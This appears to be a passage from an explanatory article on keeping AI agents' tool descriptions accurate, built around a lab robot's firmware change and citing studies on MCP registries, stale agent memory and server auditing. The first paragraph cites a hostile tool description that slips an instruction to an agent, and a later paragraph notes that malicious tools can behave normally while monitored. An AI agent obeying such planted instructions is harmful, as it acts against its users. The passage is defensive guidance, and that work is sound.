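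Success rates in such tests don't show how common hostile descriptions are. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified only six hostile descriptions among the suspicious ones in one public registry. One has the model mark an email as handled after finishing its current task, an instruction that looks much like an ordinary workflow rule.

### Keeping descriptions accurate

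The simplest protection against the homing error is to record which firmware version each description applies to. Before every session, software should compare that version with the installed one and, if they differ, refuse to start until someone has checked the description. Showing the version to the model does little. When Xu and colleagues put a version number in every tool description and announced the update in the request, the success rate of agents with outdated experience rose only from 46% to 50%. Version numbers also don't reflect changes that nobody records, such as a technician's new setting.

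Correcting the docstring may not be enough if the agent's conversation history or notes still describe the tool's old behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time, even when the tool definition listed the new field or values. When agents kept notes in a memory file, 60% to 73% of the files recorded the old usage. After an update, a laboratory should therefore start a new conversation and check or delete the agent's notes. If the old conversation has to continue, the laboratory should put the correction in the user's request, because complete documentation raised success to 99% when placed there but only to 54–55% when placed in the system prompt or tool description.

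Automatic tests can catch other errors. Some of these errors can be found without a robot because the definition contradicts itself. *SPRING-5* (2026) describes a schema in which a year must be an integer but defaults to the text "dontcare". Others appear only when a program runs the documented example and checks the result. But the usual example for `aspirate` begins with `home()`, so it would pass both before and after the firmware update. The test would expose the false sentence only if it moved the arm out of position and called `aspirate` without homing first.

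Generating descriptions from code would also keep them consistent with it. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) reports that a model predicted a function's output 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately from documentation generated to match the code than from documentation written by people or produced by a simpler generator. This method covers only behaviour that the code contains, so it would have missed the homing step, which was in the firmware. A false description can also spread into software built from it. *RubricRefine* (2026) points out that a checker that enforces its contract will do so even when the contract is wrong. The same applies to a gate.

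Someone should review a third-party tool's description before an agent sees it, and the harness should keep the approved copy and block any changed version until it has been reviewed. One review at installation isn't enough, because MCP allows a server to replace its definitions during a session. A reviewer can remove promotional claims and instructions about unrelated tools, but a filter can't reject every instruction, because some state legitimate preconditions, such as "Call remove_lid first". Reviewing the description also doesn't establish whether the code matches it, and the code can change while the description stays the same.

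Developers often leave out information that would help a reviewer. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 servers at random. Only 48.8% completed the first exchange of messages with the test program. Of the tools found, 58.8% had no safety annotations, which are optional labels that can, for example, mark a tool as read-only.

Recorded behaviour is the best check on the homing sentence. If `aspirate` homes the arm, the controller's log should show a homing move during every call. The first transfer after the update would lack that move, so the log would show the change even if nobody had noted the new version. For software tools, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) ran nine deliberately vulnerable servers in an isolated environment. This exposed all seven JavaScript servers, which the team's code analysis had missed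 because it could not properly read the language. Faghih and colleagues also recommend giving models records of how tools have behaved in earlier use.

Logs have gaps too. For example, they don't record whether a lid is on if no sensor detects it, and a malicious tool may behave normally while someone is monitoring it. A mismatch between a tool's description and its logged behavior also doesn't show which is wrong, since new firmware may have a bug and the docstring may correctly describe what the robot should do.

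An agent can make the same comparison after each call. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch, success rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. These agents made more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. When the service automatically returned the result, success rose from 45% to 79%. In most of the remaining failures, the returned result showed the error but the agent did not act on it.

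`aspirate` could similarly return whether it homed the arm. This would help less than it does with a calendar entry, which an agent can correct afterwards, because the tip would already have missed the well by the time the message arrived.
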